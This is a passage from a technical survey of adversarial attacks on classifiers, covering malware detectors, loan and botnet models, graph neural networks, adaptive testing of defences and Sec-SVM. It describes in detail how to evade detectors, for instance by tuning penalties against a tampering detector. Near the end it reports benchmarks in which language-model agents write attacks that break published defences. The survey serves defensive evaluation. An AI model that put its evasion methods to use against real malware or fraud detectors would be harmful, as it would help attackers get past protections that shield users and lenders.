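where $\delta$ is the planned change and $\eta$ the side effects. In the toy detector from the first section, adding the camera and Bluetooth features lowers the score from 0.8 to −0.1. If the Bluetooth code also contains a suspicious web address, with its weight of +0.9, the score returns to 0.8 and the detector flags the app. Side effects can help the attacker too, since they don't follow the gradient in either direction. An attacker who starts from the best vector that the feature-space constraints allow, however, can't gain from them.

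Two theorems connect the spaces. Under the first, a real attack can exist only if some permitted vector fools the model. Under the second, such a vector guarantees that a real attack exists if the attacker can produce every permitted vector through valid edits. The first theorem helps defenders because a proof that no permitted vector fools the model also rules out attacks on real objects, but only if the permitted set includes everything a real attacker can do. A set that only allows additions, for example, misses attacks that hide strings.

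Budgets that limit the number of changed features are another weak point. Inserting one piece of code may change dozens of entries, and the attacker has little reason to care how many. A certificate of robustness to ten changed features may therefore fail to cover a single real edit. Pierazzi and colleagues likewise consider limits on the size of the feature change less relevant to attacks on real objects. They tested their attack on a dataset of 170,000 apps. It evaded both Drebin and a hardened version with more even weights, and took a few minutes per app on average.

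### Rounding fractions to yes or no

Yes/no features are a problem even for an attacker who only changes the feature vector. A gradient attack moves in small steps and ends at fractional values, but an app either has a permission or doesn't. The attacker has to round each of these values to 0 or 1, which can undo the attack.

Suppose a malicious app scores 0.9 and lacks three features, whose weights are −1.0, −0.8 and −0.6. (This example uses a linear score to keep the arithmetic short, but an attacker would need gradients only for a model such as a neural network.) The search sets these features to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. The score is now $0.9 - 0.45 - 0.32 - 0.18 = -0.05$, so the attack appears to have worked.

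Rounding at 0.5 sets all three values back to 0, and the score returns to 0.9. Random rounding sets each feature to 1 with a probability equal to its fractional value. The app then evades detection if the first feature or both of the others become 1, which happens about 52% of the time. A third method, prioritised rounding, sorts the features by the size of their change, switches them on one at a time and queries the model after each. Here it stops after the first feature, at a score of −0.1.

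*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* compares these methods on vectors of 10,000 Android features. The Carlini–Wagner attack tends to spread many small changes across the vector. It fooled an undefended neural network 100% of the time with prioritised rounding, but only 49.45% of the time with the better of the two older methods. An attack designed to change as few features as possible lost much less effectiveness under the better older method, where it succeeded 94.88% of the time.

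Careless rounding also makes defences look stronger than they are. Against PAD-SMA, which combines adversarial training with a detector for tampered inputs, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 8.25% of the time with the better of the older rounding methods and 36.82% of the time with prioritised rounding.

### Training on vectors to stop real attacks

Adversarial training needs many altered examples, and altering real objects takes much longer than altering their feature vectors. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for Windows malware, a gradient attack produced an altered vector in 0.002 seconds, while an attack that modified and tested a real program took 45 seconds. Defenders would therefore like training on altered vectors to protect against altered programs too.

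Berger and colleagues tested this on three Android detectors: Drebin, a neural network that used Drebin's features, and MaMaDroid, which classifies apps by how often their code passes from one family of functions to another. They altered 40 malicious apps, added the results to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. They did this once for each attack on real apps and each of two feature-space attacks, one that used a greedy search and one that added random noise. Neither feature-space attack checked whether a working app could have the resulting vector.

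The table shows the percentage of 100 altered malicious apps that each detector caught. Each cell gives the results for two attacks on real apps, in the same order.

| Detector and part altered | No retraining | Retrained on the same real attack | Retrained on greedy search | Retrained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, code | 65, 80 | 90, 92 | 80, 78 | 69, 85 |
| Drebin, manifest | 42, 47 | 88, 84 | 53, 59 | 55, 53 |
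| Neural network, code | 77, 84 | 80, 84 | 74, 84 | 78, 83 |
| Neural network, manifest | 61, 59 | 88, 81 | 50, 51 | 62, 63 |
| MaMaDroid, code structure | 0, 0 | 77, 96 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Feature-space retraining did not help MaMaDroid. The real attacks on MaMaDroid moved code around, which shifted value from some features to others, and neither feature-space attack imitated that. Feature-space retraining helped Drebin in most cases, though usually much less than retraining on real apps, and it sometimes harmed the neural network. Even retraining on real apps barely changed how well the neural network caught altered code. With only 100 test apps, differences of a few points may be noise.

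The good results in the third column come from detectors trained on the same attack they were tested against. Retraining protected unevenly against other attacks. Retraining the neural network on code attacks lowered its detection of manifest attacks by five to seven points. The attackers also knew only which features the detector used, and they didn't adjust their changes to the retrained model. The experiment shows that altered vectors can be a poor substitute for altered apps, but it doesn't show that retraining on real apps would stop an adaptive attacker.

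Dyrmishi and colleagues trained models on unrealistic adversarial examples, attacked them with realistic ones, and found that how well the training protected the models depended on the domain. For botnet traffic, they generated the unrealistic examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the result within the budget. None of these examples satisfied the known constraints on network traffic. Training on them still raised robust accuracy from 0%, 71% and 85% to 100% on the three datasets, as did training on realistic examples.

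Training on unrealistic examples partly protected a text classifier but barely helped a Windows malware detector. Replacing words in film reviews with synonyms reduced the text classifier's accuracy to 5.49%. Accuracy under this attack rose to 9.34% after training on unrealistic reviews with scrambled characters, and to 17.72% after training on synonym attacks. The malware detector caught 76.25% of altered programs without retraining, 76.83% after retraining on unrealistic feature vectors generated by projected gradient descent (PGD), and 95.24% after retraining on altered programs. Using four times as many PGD vectors didn't help.

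They explain this geometrically, by comparing the directions in which the two kinds of attack moved each example. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic but 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. In the malware data, attacks on real programs also moved examples much further from the original than feature-space attacks did.

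Adding constraints to the feature-space attack did not close this gap. One set of malware vectors satisfied every constraint the researchers had written, but retraining on it left detection at 75.75%. Constraints can rule out many impossible vectors without directing the search towards the changes that real attacks make.

### Loans, traffic and other tables

Constraints are easier to write down for a table of loan applications, because many of them are definitions or accounting rules. A feature may have a fixed range, an applicant may be unable to change it, or other features may determine it. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines the attack as the smallest change that fools the model and satisfies a list of inequalities:

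$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta) \le b, \quad y\, f(x+\delta) < 0.$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so the last condition means that the score has the wrong sign. The function $g$ can describe linear limits or non-linear relations between features.

In data from Lending Club, a US lender, the instalment $I$ depends on the loan amount $L$, the interest rate per period $R$ and the number of periods $T$:

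$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

A loan of \$10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of about \$332. If an attack lowers the instalment to \$250 and leaves the other three values alone, the row can't describe a real loan, and the lender can detect this by recalculating the instalment. An applicant who wants a lower instalment could ask for 60 months instead, which gives about \$222, but the longer term may also affect the model's output.

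*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) presents two attacks that account for such rules. Both convert each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies it. For example, the rule $a \le b$ becomes $\max(0, a-b)$, and $a = b$ becomes $|a-b|$. The first attack, C-PGD, follows the gradient of the model's loss minus the total penalty, and repairs some violations directly after each step. The second, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with copies of the original row, which already satisfies the rules, then repeatedly combines and mutates them. It keeps the rows that do best at fooling the model, staying close to the original and satisfying the rules. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients.

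The table shows success rates against neural networks, as percentages of the rows attacked.

| Attack | Loans: fools the model | Loans: also obeys every rule | Botnet: fools the model | Botnet: also obeys every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 22.03 | 9.85 | 17.57 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 |

Ordinary PGD never produced a valid row, so a test based on it would have made both models look perfectly robust, even though the last row of the table shows that its failure had little to do with the models. C-PGD failed on the botnet data because the penalties for 360 rules pulled the gradient in conflicting directions. Random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees, were harder to attack, and MoEvA2 succeeded against them in 5% to 42% of cases across four datasets.

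Adversarial retraining on rows generated by MoEvA2 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.8% on the botnet network, but only from 97.48% to 85.20% on the loan network. The researchers also tried adding features that record whether exactly one of two existing features is above its average. The attacker had to keep these consistent with the rest of the row, and success on the loan network fell to 80.43%. In a deployed system, however, the lender would compute the extra features itself, so a real applicant's values would automatically be consistent. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from making the algorithm's search harder rather than making fraud harder.

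*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) combines the two approaches, running an improved gradient attack first and then the slower genetic search. ("Adaptive" here refers to the size of the gradient steps, not knowledge of a defence.) In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran the combined attack on over 200 models and five datasets. On the loan data, five neural architectures with ordinary training had similar clean accuracy, between 66% and 70%, but under attack four of them fell below 8% while the fifth, STG, kept 53.6%.

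Adversarial training raised one architecture's robust accuracy on the loan data from 7.9% to 70.3% and another's from 0% to 63.0%. But training collapsed for a third architecture, STG, leaving it with 15.6% accuracy even on clean data. The benchmark also shows that attacks that ignore constraints are poor tests, because under ordinary training a model's robustness to them had no relation to its robustness to attacks that satisfy them.

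Every architecture kept at least 92% accuracy under attack on the Windows malware data, but that doesn't seem enough to call the models completely robust, as Simonetto and colleagues do. Accuracy after an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed rows that would have fooled the model. That could have happened here, since the attack had to search over 24,222 features, most of which appear in each constraint.

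A valid change can still be too difficult to make. An applicant can misstate an income in seconds but can't acquire ten years of credit history, even if the two changes are equally large in the table. Like Nettack's budget, the size of a change doesn't measure the effort it requires. One way to account for effort is to replace the usual distance with a weighted sum, $\sum_i c_i|\delta_i|$, where $c_i$ is the effort needed to change feature $i$ by one unit.

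*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on tabular data. LowProFool concentrates its changes on features that experts consider less important. This makes the changes harder to notice, but the attack doesn't measure the effort they require from the attacker. CaFA, a cost-aware attack, runs a gradient search and then moves the result to a row that satisfies rules extracted from the data. It changes fewer features, by smaller amounts, than earlier attacks. Djilani and colleagues couldn't use CaFA in their experiments because the tool that extracts the rules can't process too many of them.

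The experiments covered TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many artificial tables. To classify a new row, the model takes a set of labelled example rows, called the context, and predicts the label without further training. The attacker could see the model's weights and the context but could change only the row to be classified. On the loan data, the combined attack reduced robust accuracy to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for an STG model with ordinary training. Attackers could also use the foundation models as surrogates, because rows that caused errors in them often caused errors in random forests and other conventional models too.

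As a defence, the researchers replaced rows in the context with attacked versions, without changing the model's weights. This raised robust accuracy on the loan data from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, but that is well below the 81.5% they report for STG with adversarial training. The STG figure is hard to reconcile with STG's collapse in *TabularBench*. Djilani and colleagues also computed robust accuracy on only one class, as the share of its attacked members that the model still classified correctly. A model that assigned every row to that class would score 100%, so these figures mean little without the error rate on the other class.

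## How is a defence tested against an attacker who knows it?

A fair test attacks the whole defended system, including any filter, detector or change to training that the defence adds. Many published tests instead run a standard attack that ignores the defence. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that when the defence is a detector, such an attack in effect searches for changes that fool a stand-in model with no detector.

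Pintor and colleagues propose counting the inputs that fool the stand-in but not the defended system. Suppose a researcher alters 100 malicious apps, using the classifier without its detector as the stand-in. Of these, 90 fool the classifier, but only 10 also get past the detector. The defended system appears to have a robust accuracy of 90%, yet 80 of the 90 apps it stopped had fooled the classifier and were caught only by the detector, which the search ignored. Pintor and colleagues also found that the versions of PGD in the four most popular attack libraries returned the last input they tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Passing all the checks doesn't prove that a model is robust.

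### Thirteen defences that had adaptive tests

By 2020, most researchers who proposed defences knew that testing them against old attacks was not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and broke all of them, although almost all had come with an adaptive test. The new attacks cut the accuracy of most of these defences to that of a baseline model, which means they added no robustness.

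The earlier tests had failed for fairly mundane reasons. Some researchers had reused an attack that broke a previous defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that could be highest on an input the model still classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences had survived.

Much of the work lies in getting useful gradients. If a defence cleans the input with a step that has no gradient, the attacker can run the real step forwards and pretend, when computing gradients, that it left the input unchanged. If a defence makes random choices $r$, the attacker averages the gradient over $n$ draws:

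$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb E_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient at any one point is nearly useless to an attacker. Its designers intended this, but an attacker can instead use only the model's outputs, as with other defences that distort gradients.

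### Getting past a classifier and a detector

When a defence adds a detector, the attacker has two goals. Let $t$ be the class the attacker wants and let $g(x')$ be the detector's score, which rises with suspicion. The system rejects any input with a score above a threshold $\tau$. In the notation of the first section, the attacker can solve

$$\min_{x' \in \Omega(x),\ d(x,x') \le k} \ \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, t\big) + \lambda\, g(x').$$

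The penalty $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much weight the search gives to the detector. At $\lambda = 0$, the search is the old, non-adaptive attack.

The toy malware detector shows why the attacker has to try several values. The app has a malware score of 0.8, and the attacker may add up to two features. As before, adding the camera lowers the score by 0.5 and adding Bluetooth lowers it by 0.4. A third harmless feature, vibration, lowers it by 0.35. A second model now gives these additions suspicion scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, and the system rejects any app whose suspicion scores total more than 1.0. With the malware score itself as the loss, the search gives these results.

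| $\lambda$ | Best additions | Malware score | Suspicion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Camera, Bluetooth | −0.10 | 1.3 | The detector rejects the app |
| 0.2 | Camera, vibration | −0.05 | 0.9 | The app passes both |
| 1 | Vibration only | 0.45 | 0.2 | The classifier flags the app |

A tester who stopped at the first row would conclude that the detector works. The attacker can find a good value of $\lambda$ by binary search, raising it when the detector rejects the input and lowering it when the classifier isn't fooled. Tramèr and colleagues describe the same search in an older attack that penalises the size of the change.

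With this formula, the attack keeps reducing suspicion even when the score is already below the threshold. Replacing $g(x')$ with $\max(0,\, g(x') - \tau)$ avoids this, and in the example any $\lambda$ above about 0.17 then works. Adding terms can also make the search harder, and Tramèr and colleagues advise doing so only when necessary. Against detectors, they often had more success with a different objective. They picked a genuine input from another class and altered the attacked input until the two produced similar activations in one of the network's inner layers.

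### Seven defences for graph neural networks

Mujkanovic and colleagues brought this kind of testing to graphs. They sorted 49 published defences by strategy and, before running any experiments, picked seven to attack, usually the most cited of each type. Their attacker knows the model, its parameters, the data and the defence, and may change any links up to a fixed number. The table gives the main idea of each defence and what was needed to attack it well.

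| Defence | Main idea | Changes to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features | Consider only links that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the main patterns in the adjacency matrix | Replace this step with one that has stable gradients |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training | Drop one term of the training loss, use several auxiliary models, and start from a strong attack on a GCN |
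| GRAND | Trains on randomly blanked features and rewards consistent predictions | Fix the random choices and start from the attack on ProGNN |
| GNNGuard | Reduces the weight of links between dissimilar nodes | Move the filter so that it doesn't hide gradients |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and plays down uncertain features | Follow gradients directly, with one constant enlarged for stability |
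| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median | Compute distances to all nodes, and start from a strong attack on another model |

The method has six steps. The first is to work out how the defence operates, and the second is to probe it with little effort, for example by reusing changes that fooled a similar model. For attacks on single nodes, the researchers also wrote a brute-force search that tries every possible link change at the target or its neighbours, keeps the one that most damages the defended model, and repeats. The search needs no gradients and can be applied to any defence without modification. It was usually the strongest single-node attack, ahead of PGD and Nettack.

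The third step is to follow gradients through the defended model. PGD on a graph assigns a probability to each possible link change. The attacker must then convert these probabilities into real changes, a difficulty that also arises with yes/no features in malware. The researchers drew 100 graphs within the budget and kept the most damaging one. For poisoning, they also computed gradients through the training run. Training is a series of small weight updates that each depend on the graph, so an attacker can calculate how one link affects the final weights.

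Fourth, the researcher repairs any gradients that the defence makes unstable or sets to zero. This may mean replacing or removing part of the defence during the search, but the final test always uses the intact defence. The attack on ProGNN needed an unusual repair because changes found with PGD worked as poisoning only if the defender trained with the same random seed. The researchers therefore attacked several auxiliary models with different seeds, picking one at random at each step.

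The fifth step is to choose a suitable loss. Most earlier attacks used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Suppose an attacker on a two-class problem can lower this probability either from 0.10 to 0.01 for a node that the model already misclassifies, or from 0.60 to 0.40 for a node that it classifies correctly. Cross-entropy rises by 2.30 for the first change and 0.41 for the second, so the attacker picks the first and gains nothing. For attacks on the whole test set, the researchers instead used the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which flattens out for nodes far from the decision boundary. This loss changes by 0.02 for the first change and 0.77 for the second, so the attacker picks the second.

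The last step is tuning the attack's settings, such as the number of gradient steps. All these steps can be quick. A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

### One number for all budgets

The experiments used two citation networks, Cora ML (2,485 papers and 5,069 links) and Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,668 links). The researchers ran both evasion and poisoning attacks against either single papers or the whole test set. For single targets, they chose 120 papers in each of five data splits, with between one and 25 links per paper. They tuned each defence, and an undefended GCN, to resist adaptive attacks as well as possible without losing clean accuracy, so poor settings are unlikely to explain a bad result.

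Two defences may rank differently at different budgets, so Mujkanovic and colleagues measure the area under a curve. At each budget $b$ they take the strongest of all their attacks, and $c(b)$ is the accuracy that remains. For single targets they use the whole area under this curve. For attacks on the whole test set they stop at the budget $b_0$, where the GNN does no better than a network that ignores the links. If that network has accuracy $a$, the relative area is

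$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a\big)\, db,$$

which they rescale so that 0% means no better than ignoring the links and 100% means perfect accuracy.

Suppose a network that ignores links is right 60% of the time. A defended GNN starts at 83% accuracy, and an old attack lowers this steadily to 60% at a budget of 12% of the links. The area between the accuracy curve and the 60% line, before rescaling, is $\tfrac12 \times 23 \times 12 = 138$. Under an adaptive attack, accuracy falls to 60% at a budget of 7%, and the area is 80.5. An undefended GCN that starts at 85% and reaches 60% at a budget of 8% has an area of 100. The defence therefore appears to help when tested with the old attack, but the adaptive attack leaves the defended GNN with a smaller area than the undefended GCN.

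In the real experiments, the adaptive attacks lowered the area by 40% on average compared with non-adaptive ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The fall in accuracy can be much smaller in percentage points. In the example, the area shrinks by 42%, but accuracy at a budget of 5% is only about seven points lower. For the non-adaptive attacks on the whole test set, the researchers ran several attacks on a GCN and transferred the most damaging one at each budget. This made those attacks stronger than usual, so the gap may be even larger for typical published tests.

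Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN against the strongest attacks on the whole test set, and most of the others were barely better. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their designers had reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML, and this inconsistency is a problem because most defences are developed on these two graphs.

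Attacks made for one defence also worked against others. Those made for ProGNN often did serious harm to other defences, although the attack made for a given defence was the most damaging in 15 of 16 comparisons. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust in the worst case. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the attacks made for it.

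### Breaking SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN looked strong against old attacks and collapsed against an adaptive one. It relies on the fact that any symmetric adjacency matrix is a sum of simple patterns:

$$A = \sum_{k} \mu_k\, v_k v_k^\top .$$

Each vector $v_k$ has one entry per node, and $\mu_k$ is the strength of the pattern, positive or negative. SVD-GCN keeps only the $r$ patterns with the largest absolute strength, then runs a GCN. The links that Nettack adds mostly affect the weak patterns, so discarding those patterns removes much of the attack.

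An attacker who knows this wants links that survive the step. Following gradients through it doesn't work well, because small changes to the graph can alter the vectors $v_k$ erratically. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced it with an approximation. They take the matrix $P = \sum_{k \le r} v_k v_k^\top$ from the clean graph. Its diagonal entry $P_{jj}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the patterns that SVD-GCN keeps can represent a change in node $j$'s links. A possible link between nodes $i$ and $j$ gets the weight $W_{ij} = (P_{ii} + P_{jj})/2$. If $\delta A$ is the attacker's change and $\operatorname{LR}$ is the low-rank step, the approximation is

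$$\operatorname{LR}(A + \delta A) \approx \operatorname{LR}(A) + \delta A \circ W,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The right-hand side has a simple, stable gradient, because the attacker computes $\operatorname{LR}(A)$ and $W$ only once.

A six-node graph shows what the weights do. One hub is linked to four leaves, and the sixth node has no links. Two patterns describe this graph exactly, so let $r = 2$. Then $P_{jj}$ is 1 for the hub, 0.25 for each leaf and 0 for the sixth node. The table compares the weight of each possible new link with the share of that link that remains after the low-rank step.

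| New link | Weight $W_{ij}$ | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hub and unlinked node | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two leaves | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Leaf and unlinked node | 0.125 | 0.36 |

The weights are too low in every case, but they rank the links correctly, which is enough to direct the search. They may also explain why the real attack did especially well by adding links to nodes that already had many.

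The researchers used these weights in gradient attacks, and adapted Nettack by adding the logarithm of $W_{ij}$ to its score for each link. When they attacked the whole test set of Cora ML, changing 2% of the links (about 100) reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. The lowest accuracy they report for budgets of up to 5% is 9%, which is worse than picking one of the seven topics at random.

SVD-GCN's designers had also tried an adaptive attack. They replaced the strongest patterns in Nettack's changes with those of the clean graph. This attack did less damage, even though it allowed fractional changes to every possible link, which no real attacker could make.

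### Adaptive attacks on features

All of these results concern changed links. Of the seven defences, only SVD-GCN is also designed to resist changed features. It applies the same low-rank step to the feature matrix, but its designers tested this only against Nettack's mixture of link and feature changes, which were mostly link changes. In preliminary experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that SVD-GCN resisted feature changes little better than an undefended GCN, even under a non-adaptive attack, so there was little reason to develop an adaptive one.

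The study doesn't show how a defence designed for features would perform, but most of its method could be used to test one. For a Cora ML paper with four neighbours, the brute-force search has about 12,400 possible link changes to try at each step. If it instead flipped the word features of that paper and its neighbours, it would have $5 \times 1{,}433 = 7{,}165$ changes to try. The test would take no more computation, so computation is a poor reason for not testing a feature defence this way. The baseline would have to change to label propagation, as explained in the second section. Attacks that change both links and features would also need a budget that weighs one kind of change against the other.

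The study also left out adversarial training, partly because a poisoning attack on it would have to simulate a training run that itself contains many attacks. Both main graphs are small because most of the defences don't scale to large ones, though the researchers ran one adaptive attack on a graph of about 170,000 papers. A stronger attack could further lower the results of the two or three better defences.

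### A graph defence from 2026

New defences still appear without adaptive tests. One example is *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a GNN with two defences. It compares each node with its neighbours in several separate feature spaces and ignores neighbours whose similarity is unusually high or low. It also draws a sphere around each class in the network's internal representation space and rejects any node that falls outside all the spheres.

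Cui and colleagues tested GJDNet against random changes, Nettack restricted to changing links, and Min-Max, a gradient attack that changes links to lower accuracy across the graph. They describe no attack designed for its filter or rejection rule. On Cora, after Min-Max changed 25% of the links, GJDNet's accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 73.9% for a GCN.

Their results for SVD-GCN suggest that such figures establish little. In their experiments, SVD-GCN kept 81.8% accuracy at a budget of 5% and 74.1% at 25%. Mujkanovic and colleagues had cut its accuracy to less than 24% at a budget of 2% in the seven-defence study, on a Cora ML graph with the same numbers of nodes, links and features as their version of Cora. The two studies used different training set-ups, but that could hardly explain such a gap. A test in which SVD-GCN looks about as robust as a GCN is too weak to show whether GJDNet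 is robust.

The rejection rule is a detector, so the attacker could use the penalty method above. Let $z$ be the node's internal representation, $m_t$ the centre of the wanted class and $r_t$ the radius of its sphere. The penalty is then

$$\max\!\big(0,\ \|z - m_t\|_2 - r_t\big).$$

GJDNet assigns a node to the nearest centre among the spheres that contain it, so moving a node towards $m_t$ helps the attacker both avoid rejection and change the predicted class. Even without such an attack, the rule rejected only 46% to 78% of altered test nodes, depending on the graph. GJDNet might still withstand the attack if the filter makes the necessary move difficult, which only an experiment could show. One paper also cannot show how common the omission is among recent defences.

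### Automating the attack

Adaptive tests have been rare partly because they take expert time. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the tests could not be automated, since no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether language models could do the work. Each model received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered each image by no more than a fixed amount. An attack succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images.

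The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 exercises from a self-study course, which were rewritten to be easy to analyse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, broke 18 of the exercises but only six of the research implementations according to the paper's results table, or nine according to a figure caption. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the research implementations (11) but fewer of the exercises (13). The cost ranged from \$0.51 to \$3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

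Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures had little to do with how robust the defences were. In 20 cases it never got the defence to run in the form the attack needed, and in another nine it couldn't make the defence differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. When a defence produced misleading gradients, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix. Fixing such gradients is the fourth step of the method for graphs, and it was the step that took the most insight with SVD-GCN.

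A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reported better results within the year. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, and the best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These figures probably understate what current models can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed their own attacks on language models, which beat more than 30 existing methods, though the agents did much worse without access to code for the earlier attacks.

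The benchmark covers only image classifiers. An agent attacking a malware detector would also have to produce an app that works, and one attacking a fraud model would have to produce links that real accounts could form. Graph benchmarks have fewer such obstacles, because most of them let the attacker change any link. An agent that could follow the six steps on graph benchmarks would be useful to anyone proposing a defence.

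When an automated adaptive attack costs only a few dollars, a designer should run one before publishing a defence, and should expect attackers to do the same once the code is public. A successful attack shows that the defence can be broken. If the attack fails, the designer needs to find out where it stopped, because the defence will look equally robust whether the agent tried every sensible attack or just couldn't install an old library.

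## Are interpretable models harder to fool?

Interpretability alone doesn't make a model robust. Short, readable rules often rely on a few strong features, so an attacker can change the decision by changing those features. But with the simplest interpretable models, the defender can calculate exactly how many changes an attacker needs, and can sometimes train the model to require more.

### The fewest changes that evade a linear score

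Take a linear detector that flags an app as malware when its score is zero or more, and let $m$ be the app's margin. Each change open to the attacker lowers the score by a fixed amount. Removing a feature with a positive weight lowers it by that weight, and adding a feature with a negative weight lowers it by the size of that weight. Call these amounts the usable weights, and sort them from largest to smallest: $a_{(1)} \ge a_{(2)} \ge \dots$. The fewest changes that evade the detector is

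$$k^* = \min\Big\{k : \ a_{(1)} + a_{(2)} + \dots + a_{(k)} > m \Big\}.$$

As the first section explained, the attacker does best by making the largest changes first, so if the $k$ largest changes don't lower the score by more than $m$, no other $k$ changes will. The formula therefore gives an attack with $k^*$ changes and a certificate that no attack with fewer changes can succeed.

Suppose two detectors give the same app a margin of 4, and the usable weights in each add up to 6. The first detector has usable weights of 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, while the second has six usable weights of 1.

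| Changes made | Score with uneven weights | Score with even weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | no more changes left | −1 |

The app evades the first detector after two changes and the second after five. (The second detector still flags the app at a score of exactly zero.) Since $k$ changes can lower the score by at most $k\,a_{(1)}$, the attacker always needs more than $m/a_{(1)}$ changes. For a given margin, this lower bound rises as the largest weight falls.

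An attacker who can add features but not remove them can exploit only negative weights, so a detector with no negative weights would be immune to additions, however uneven its other weights were. But harmless features could then never count in an app's favour, which would probably cause more false alarms. An attacker who can hide strings from the scanner could also still lower the score.

### Capping the largest weight

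In 2017, Demontis and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Sec-SVM. Drebin's original classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which chooses its weights by solving

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12 w^\top w + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i)\big),$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for malware and $-1$ for a benign app. The first term keeps the weights small overall. The second penalises every training app whose score isn't on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and $C$ sets the balance between the two.

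If an attacker changes $K$ features, the average fall in the score per change satisfies

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{K} \ \le\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}| \ \le\ \max_j |w_j| .$$

Adding a penalty on the largest weight during training can reduce this fall. Sec-SVM has much the same effect by setting upper and lower limits on every weight. After each training step, the algorithm moves any weight outside these limits to the nearest limit. As the limits tighten, more weights sit exactly at a limit, so many become equal.

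The cap works only because the SVM's training fixes the scale of the scores. Halving every weight and the constant $b$ would halve every margin, leaving $k^*$ unchanged. But the second term of the formula pushes training scores to at least 1 away from the threshold, and with capped weights the model can reach that distance only by using more features.

Demontis and colleagues compared Sec-SVM with an ordinary SVM on 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 apps and kept the 10,000 most informative features. They set each detector to flag 1% of benign apps, then attacked it with full knowledge of its weights. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, whereas Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. They describe this as about a tenfold improvement, though fifteen is only 7.5 times two. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in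 the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

This test was already adaptive, and it was unusually reliable because no other attack on a linear score could do better under the same limits on which features can change.

The experiment also included a detector that averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. This evened out the weights somewhat, and the largest was about 1. The detector had the best detection rate without an attack, above 96%, but was less robust than Sec-SVM. A version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which the attacker could not remove, detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

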